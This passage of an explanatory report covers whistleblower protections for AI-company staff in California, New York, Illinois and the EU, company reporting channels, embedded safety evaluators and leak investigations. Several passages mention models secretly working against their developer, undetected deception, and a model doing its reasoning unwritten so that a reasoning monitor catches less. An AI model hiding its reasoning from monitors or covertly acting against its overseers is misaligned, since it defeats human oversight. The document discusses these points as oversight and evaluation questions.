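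Section 1102.5 gives her a little more protection. Objecting to superiors counts as a report to people with authority over her, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law. Her concern about child-exploitation content comes closest to meeting that requirement, because producing such material is a crime. Her opposition to erotica for adults looks more like a disagreement about policy. OpenAI could also argue that she had disclosed no violation, since it had not yet released the feature. No retaliation claim by her seems to have become public, and her statement quoted in the press denies the discrimination but does not accuse OpenAI of retaliation.

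### New York's broader rule

Other places protect a wider range of reports, as the table shows.

| | Who has protection | Reporting a danger that breaks no law | Telling the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, section 1102.5** | Employees | Not protected | Not protected |
| **California, SB 53** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected if the risk is catastrophic | Not protected |
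| **New York, section 740** | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected |
| **Illinois, Whistleblower Act** | Employees, but not independent contractors | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Possibly protected from January 2027, for breaches of the state's AI law |
| **EU, Whistleblower Directive** | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | Mostly not protected | Protected in some circumstances |

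Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects someone who reports a practice that she reasonably believes breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths and has no list of qualifying incidents. LawAI notes that it can cover significant harm to one person. It would therefore protect an employee in New York who reasonably expected a model to kill 40 people and reported this to the government. It would also protect a contractor hired to test the model who made the same report.

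The section set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* also protects reports to a broad list of recipients, including Congress, state legislatures, elected local bodies and any of their members or employees. It protects testimony to a public body investigating the employer's practices, which could have covered New York staff who testified about their own companies to the City Council in October 2026.

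Unlike California's law, this one requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem, before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious or if the practice could endanger a child's welfare. She can also skip it if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would hide the evidence, that telling the supervisor would get someone hurt, or that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

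Beiermeister's warning about minors would have fitted this law much better than SB 53, though she would still have had to show that the danger was specific and that OpenAI dismissed her for raising it. The reason for a dismissal is harder to prove in New York than in California, because the employer has a defence if it acted for a reason other than the report, and the statute does not require clear and convincing evidence of this. The engineer who copied files to her laptop might therefore win in California and lose in New York. In New York she would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury, her old job, lost pay and a penalty of up to $10,000, as well as punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. If the judge found that her case had no basis in law or fact, she might have to pay the company's legal costs.

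New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, adds no protection for employees who report AI risks. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described an early version that would have barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed such risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The version in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has no such section. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

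The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but other New York law does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe New York as lacking them entirely. Once the Act is in force, a false safety statement or an unreported incident will break state law, and section 740 of New York's Labor Law will protect employees who report it. Anyone may also report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the Act itself doesn't protect employees who do so.

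### Illinois from January 2027

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These provisions copy most of the whistleblower chapter in California's SB 53, including the definition of a covered employee, the thresholds for a catastrophe, the anonymous channel, the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors. California already required an anonymous channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the one in Illinois as going beyond California's approach.

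In Illinois, a covered employee may report to the state's emergency management agency as well as the attorney general, whereas California's law oddly omits its own emergency agency. The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* does not repeat California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders or lawyers' fees. The Act also creates no right to sue of its own, so employees would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

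That general law is broader than SB 315. It already protects an employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a practice she believes in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. She does not have to be a covered employee or expect more than 50 casualties. However, Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* notes that the general law has excluded independent contractors since 2025.

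SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that could matter more than all the provisions copied from California. It bars employers from retaliating against employees who disclose in good faith "any violation" of the new AI law. The Whistleblower Act's main provisions specify who must receive a report, such as a government agency or a supervisor, but this sentence does not. An employee who told a newspaper that her company had published a false safety statement could argue that the sentence protects her. The company would reply that lawmakers would not have protected disclosures to the press without saying so. The provision is not yet in force and no court has ruled on it, so anyone who relies on it early will be taking a considerable risk.

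### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that Act.

The Directive covers many people whom California leaves out. It protects contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and suppliers' workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Like section 1102.5, the Directive concerns breaches of the law, but it also includes conduct that defeats a law's purpose. The focus on breaches is less restrictive in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A researcher in Paris whose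 employer ignored such a risk could report the failure as a breach.

She could sometimes also go to the press. The Directive protects a public disclosure if she has already reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She may go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to get the breach dealt with. This would protect some of the people whom California law leaves unprotected when the attorney general has not answered them for months.

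The Directive's rule on proof is also more favourable to employees than California's. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In California she would first need evidence connecting the report to the harm.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer the office's follow-up questions without giving their names. The Directive's protection for such reports did not begin until about eight months after the tool opened.

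An employee in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about her company's conduct in Europe, but she might have little protection at home. A European court would be unlikely to have authority over her employment in California, and Section 1102.5 refers to violations of local, state and federal law but not foreign law. She would be safer if the conduct also broke an American law and she reported it to an American agency as well.

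### Known use of these channels

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public retaliation cases under SB 53's whistleblower chapter and no public figures on how many employees have used it. This shows very little about how many reports there have been, because covered employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public-records law and companies do not have to publish how often staff use their internal channels. The European AI Office does not seem to have published figures for its tool either.

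From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report on covered employees' disclosures. It will contain only anonymised totals, and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a trade secret or public safety. According to the text in AGORA, the report covers only covered employees' disclosures under the new chapter. If the accountant in the earlier example disclosed her company's false statement under section 1102.5, the totals would not have to include her disclosure.

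The authorities may have little power to act on the reports they receive. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has created a catastrophic risk without breaking the law. The attorney general can pass a covered employee's report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks.

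## How do companies let employees raise concerns and share information?

AI company employees who want to warn someone without leaking can report the problem inside the company or give an opinion in public. Since late 2026, some can also talk to outside evaluators working in the company's offices. Companies keep a good deal of control over these channels, for instance by deciding who reads an internal report and often which employees an evaluator may question.

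### OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. The current version of the policy, which OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, covers contractors and interns as well as employees, whereas SB 53 does not cover contractors.

OpenAI staff can report misconduct, including breaches of the law or company policy, to a manager, the personnel, legal or compliance teams, or the company's hotline. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally gives the reporter an update within 30 days.

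The process is looser for AI safety concerns, meaning any good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm, whether or not someone has broken a rule. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these in ordinary discussions at work, because they often require a lot of context, but anyone can take one to the compliance team or the hotline at any time. Compliance then consults experts and may refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadline for this review, and OpenAI does not consider it a formal investigation. The aim is to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

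Suppose an engineer discovers that her team switched off a monitoring system for a week while staff were using an unreleased model. If a research director accepted the risk after a proper discussion, compliance could close the case without deciding whether the director was right. The engineer might have a stronger case if she could show that someone intentionally broke a safety policy, because OpenAI treats that as misconduct.

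OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a poor review after making a report may therefore have to argue that the review was retaliation. OpenAI also promises not to punish staff for going to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. LawAI doubts that SB 53 covers reports to members of Congress, so this promise may go further than the Act.

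Employees may struggle to enforce such promises. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), points out that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, and that an internal policy seldom gives employees rights they can use in court. AIWI supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns. It had reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy and shared its findings with the company, which replied that it was already working on a revision. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical.

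The biggest improvement may be the larger role for compliance. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier arrangement, which sent reports through the same legal team that would defend the company in a dispute. AIWI still could not tell how independent compliance is of OpenAI's lawyers and executives. It also found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no way to appeal against a decision. An employee who disagrees with the outcome can go to a government agency, but OpenAI does not offer an independent review.

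### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. It had not published its policies on other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and their reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Because both recipients are company leaders, an employee who suspects the leadership as a whole might well prefer to write to the attorney general.

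Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but research partners and evaluation organisations also seem able to use the channel. The company considers these internal reports legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI was not sure which law it meant. SB 53 has since given that claim a fairly good legal basis, because a large developer that breaks its published framework also breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects employees who report that to a superior.

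Anthropic also went further than OpenAI by committing to monitor the system and to have both insiders and outsiders review it. Neither company seems to publish how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

As of January 2026, AIWI had found no published whistleblowing policy from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since OpenAI has published its policy, which also applies only to people who work for the company.

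Companies' descriptions of their own policies are hard to check without the text. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies all said they protected staff who reported in good faith and did not require them to be certain. Job candidates and lawyers advising former employees cannot find out whether a private policy is better than OpenAI's.

### Do employees trust the channels?

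AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies drew on interviews with current and former staff. Many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system, according to *Call on AI Companies*. Interviews like these can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could provide better evidence. It asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results or sample size seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The survey is voluntary, so the people who answer may be unhappier than their colleagues. Because it is also anonymous, AIWI has to use trick questions about the industry to screen out people who only pretend to work at these companies.

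Figures from other industries give employees some reason to be wary of reporting internally. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission data suggesting that about 75% of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, but that internal reporters made up 95% of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator. The populations differ somewhat, and part of the gap exists because a company can hardly punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

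The order of reporting also has legal consequences. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who reports a securities violation inside the company but not to the SEC. AIWI therefore advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they raise anything serious internally. Companies want to hear about problems first, and an internal report is often the fastest way to get a mistake fixed, as when the engineer who found the disabled monitor may only need someone to switch it back on.

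### Posts and research papers

OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. When it published the January policy, it said that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure, because the technology is important for national security (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's policy counts leaks to the media and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It treats taking documents out of the company's computer systems as theft unless the law protects it. OpenAI asks staff to report misconduct, so an employee can use the same hotline to report a dangerous model or a colleague who told a journalist about it. The rules differ by country. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that the law sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time.

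AI companies publish little about what staff may post under their own names, so the best evidence is what the companies have tolerated. In September 2026 Anthropic researchers wrote publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company referred CNN to a post by one of the researchers. Research papers can reveal much more technical detail than opinions like these, and companies commonly review them before publication.

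The best-known dispute over such a review took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored relevant research and the authors had submitted it a day before their deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. Gebru asked who had objected and said she would plan her departure if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she maintains that it fired her. The paper was published in 2021.

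Commercial secrecy has since become a more important reason to hold papers back. In April 2025 current and former researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A company has good reason to keep its methods from rivals, and a paper describing a security flaw can help attackers. But the company's own employees decide whether a finding is too sensitive to publish, even when it might embarrass the company, and outsiders rarely hear about papers that are withheld.

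### METR's team inside Anthropic

Evaluators can partly get around this problem by examining secret evidence and publishing a conclusion without revealing the secrets. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for METR's review of a pilot risk report, though METR depended on what Anthropic chose to provide.

The employee-like access that Anthropic announced for six METR staff on 15 October 2026 goes much further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish everything because some safety information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to know roughly as much about its systems as it does and to give the public their reasoned conclusions.

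Anthropic employees may tell METR's team anything they would tell a colleague working on the risk of misaligned models, except for a few categories of information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Model architecture is the most debatable exclusion. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. To reduce the risk of leaks, the team doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

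But architecture can matter for safety. If a company redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it out, a system that monitors its written reasoning would catch less, and an evaluator who did not know about the redesign could overrate the monitoring. NDTV reported that a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that such overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk was a main source of conflict between companies and evaluators. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

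Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require only narrow redactions in predefined categories. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work in its report, according to NDTV. These terms are not typical even at Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

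Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI, too, would give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task. The organisations can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

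| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first assessment covers that single run |
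| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the most detailed terms. It describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

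OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. This category is much broader than Anthropic's, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce may say if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report.

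The restriction on internal models may matter most. The public will learn from this pilot how well OpenAI tests its released models, but nothing about its unreleased ones, which may be more capable. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

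OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, under the terms it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had wanted time to fix problems first. Delaying publication is common practice for software flaws, because publishing a flaw in a monitoring system before the company has fixed it could help someone exploit it. The case for delay is weaker when a finding concerns a decision by managers, which nobody can exploit in that way.

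### What an employee may tell an evaluator

Suppose the engineer who found the disabled monitor wants to tell an evaluator who hasn't asked about it. At Anthropic, she could go to METR's desks and explain what happened, as long as she left out any information in the excluded categories.

An OpenAI employee with a concern might approach someone from Apollo. If she is not on the list of employees OpenAI has approved for these conversations, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive discussion with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would make it very hard for her to stay anonymous. If she is on the list, Apollo can listen, but it cannot publish her account unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines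 to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for checking, because employees can be wrong about work outside their own team and an offhand remark in a published report could mislead readers. The company also points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but they have to know whom to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help evaluators because "they tell you what you're missing." She thought only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and noted that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

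Staff may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected a chilling effect because OpenAI had dismissed three researchers that October over information they shared with an outside collaborator. He also objected that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's right to publish on Anthropic's practices is broader in that respect.

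One of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, and the publisher of Mother Jones has sued the company, so neither is neutral. But Transluce, which agreed to the terms, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a second assessment with broader access for early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

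## How do companies investigate and punish leaks?

An AI company that suspects a leak usually works out who had the information, questions those people and dismisses anyone it decides is responsible. It seldom sues, and most of the publicly known lawsuits concern employees accused of taking secrets to a competitor. No AI developer is publicly known to have sued an employee over a safety warning.

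### What secrecy protects

A model's weights are usually a developer's most valuable secret. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the weights are files that a thief could copy. The thief could then run the model without paying to train it, remove its safeguards and ignore the developer's rules on use, and the developer could not take it back. Architectures and training methods are harder to exploit, but an engineer can take them to a rival from memory. Leaked security details help intruders, and leaked plans for unreleased products help competitors.

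The best argument for secrecy concerns public safety as well as profit. If a model can help someone design a biological weapon, the developer's monitoring protects the public only while the developer controls the weights. A company that loses its lead to theft may also feel it has less time for testing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, made much the same case that June in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He argued that American developers guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically handing them to the Chinese government.

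In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies based in China. The files described the data centres where Google trains and runs large models, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room at its offices. According to the Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report on the criminal complaint, cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera inside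 the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, which carries a sentence of up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and said there was trade-secret material on his computer. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the case a serious threat to national security, but prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. In November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according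 to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

Prosecutors had earlier pointed to Alfozan's contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. A job offer could explain an interest in OpenAI's plans, but it is not espionage. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

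These cases justify strict protection for weights and technical designs, but they are a poor argument for hiding a company's conduct, since news of a skipped safety test helps nobody build a model. Employment contracts rarely make this distinction. Elon Musk's xAI requires staff to keep secret any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, according to its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer. A failed safety test could easily fit that description. The company also wrote that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, including its system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives), although it had started publishing those of its chatbot Grok three months earlier.

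### Limiting who can see what

The mildest response to leaks is to show the material to fewer people. xAI restricts Grok's code and the specifications of its data centres to a small group of engineers and executives, and limits transfers of data out of its systems, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary on the company's lawsuits. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI put some projects in a "tent". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, for example, staff in the tent could discuss the work in shared offices only with others in the tent.

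Restrictions like these make it harder for a company's own staff to check its work. A safety researcher without access to a project cannot notice that its team has dropped a test, and if she hears a rumour about it, she may have too little evidence to make a legally protected report. By contrast, Anthropic gives up some secrecy to get more readers by requiring that at least 200 employees receive each full risk report.

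### Tracing a leak

After a leak, the company can check who had access to the information. Computer systems commonly record who opened a file and when, and xAI also monitors its systems for unusual downloads. Investigators can also use other workplace records. The complaint against Alfozan cites his alleged searches in a workplace tool for meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. OpenAI said that its own AI models had helped it work out where the recorder came from.

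Access records show who opened a leaked document, but that list is often long. Suppose 40 of a company's 2,000 employees opened one leaked document and 40 opened another. If one person leaked both, and everyone else's reading was unrelated, fewer than one innocent person would appear on both lists on average. In practice, colleagues on the same project read the same documents, so the lists might have 30 names in common, 29 of them innocent. The leaker might not be on either list if they heard about the documents in conversation.

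Tracing can also deter people who don't plan to leak anything. An employee who wants to check a concern about a model may avoid opening the test results because her name would be added to the list of people who opened them.

### Interviews and personal devices

Investigators then question the people they suspect. An American company can generally dismiss an employee who refuses to answer, because the constitutional right to silence limits only the government. The company's lawyers may sit in, but they represent the company, and what the employee tells them can end up in court. xAI wrote in its complaint that the engineer, Xuechen Li, had admitted in a handwritten document, with his own lawyer present, that he took confidential information.

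A company's right to inspect an employee's own phone or laptop depends largely on what she signed. Under xAI's agreement, a departing employee must hand over copies of any confidential information on her personal systems, delete the originals and give the company access "as reasonably requested" to check that she has done so. She also agrees that any breach or threatened breach would cause xAI irreparable harm. That helps the company seek an injunction, although a judge doesn't have to agree that the harm is irreparable.

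California bars employers from demanding the passwords to employees' personal accounts, but an employer investigating misconduct may ask to see messages that it reasonably believes are relevant. Companies have some reason to worry about outside messaging services. The US Justice Department alleges that Samaneh Ghandali, while working at Google, transferred hundreds of its files to channels on a third-party communications platform, and that copies later reached work devices at two other companies. But a researcher who used a private app to discuss a safety paper may have months of unrelated conversations on the same phone, some with colleagues who would not want the company to read them.

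### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, The Information reported at the time. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. OpenAI did not say publicly what either of them had shared.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal at OpenAI then. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work)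 by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think this was a secret, because in July 2023 OpenAI had publicly given its Superalignment team four years to reach its goal.

He believed he was fired over a different document, a 2023 memo that described OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to board members, and HR formally warned him for doing so. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was why he was not just getting another warning. OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure. The company had also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation. He replied that he had not remembered at first who he had sent the brainstorming document to.

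Both sides agree that he gave an internal document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it contained anything confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had not annoyed its leaders. It would help to know how the company had treated other employees who asked outsiders for feedback, but OpenAI has not published that. A similar disagreement about informal permission arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers.

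Even if Aschenbrenner was right about the motive, the law in 2024 might not have protected him, because security can be dangerously weak without breaking any law. Under SB 53, a similar memo might now be protected if its author was a covered employee and could connect the theft of a model to a specific danger of catastrophe.

Izmailov does not seem to have given a comparable account in public, so outsiders know neither what he allegedly leaked nor who received it.

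### Meta's dismissals

In February 2025 Meta told The Verge that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to fire more. A spokesperson said that Meta reminds staff that leaking internal information is against its policies "no matter the intent". The press had recently published remarks that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made at a staff meeting.

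Meta did not name the 20 people it dismissed or describe what they had shared. Nothing suggests that any of them had warned about AI, and many Meta employees work on other things. But under the policy as the spokesperson described it, an employee who leaked evidence of a danger would be treated the same as one who leaked gossip about Zuckerberg, unless whistleblower law protected her. Announcing the dismissals also warned the rest of Meta's staff against leaking.

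### Secrets taken to a rival

xAI's case against Li shows how quickly a court can act when a company has evidence of copying. Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and had access to all of its technology. According to the complaint, he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares on 25 July 2025, and copied confidential files to his own storage the same day. He allegedly deleted his browser history and renamed and compressed the files to hide what he had done. Three days later he resigned to join OpenAI.

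xAI sued him on 28 August for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, fraud and unlawful computer access. Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order five days later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to give up his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to list every place he had stored it. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI for any competitor, or even discuss the subject with a competitor's staff or customers.

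The order covered only devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI, and it let him object where compliance might incriminate him. At the hearing, his lawyer had raised the possibility of a criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li, but xAI also sued OpenAI that September, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had moved there at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI then asked for six months to investigate further, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused the request (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate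 in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

She dismissed an amended version on 15 June 2026 and did not let xAI try again. In her view, OpenAI had asked Li routine questions about his past projects, and if that counted as encouraging theft, any employer that interviewed an experienced candidate could face a lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). The decision did not settle xAI's separate claims against Li.

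xAI's early success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. As Beck Reed Riden points out, the restraining order kept Li from starting his new job, so xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used anything he took. Nor could it rely on the likelihood that its former engineers would use what they knew, because California does not treat a new job with a competitor as evidence of theft.

Proving that a rival has used a stolen file is especially hard in AI. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, WeRide persuaded a federal court that a competitor had probably used its code, partly because the competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities just ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. AI developers release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is weaker evidence, and even the developers cannot fully explain what gave a model a particular ability. A company therefore has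 good reason to act against the employee while the stolen files are still on her laptop.

A company could use the same methods against a whistleblower who had copied files. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials or a lawyer might defeat a trade-secret claim, but she would have to raise it after her former employer had sued. In its amended complaint against OpenAI, xAI listed Grok's "safety tuning protocols" among its trade secrets, so a company could consider the subject of her warning a stolen trade secret.

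### Meta's arbitration against a critic

Meta accused Sarah Wynn-Williams, the author of *Careless People*, of criticizing the company in breach of the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. On 12 March 2025, the day after the book came out, an arbitrator found that Meta was likely to prove its claim and issued an emergency order against her.

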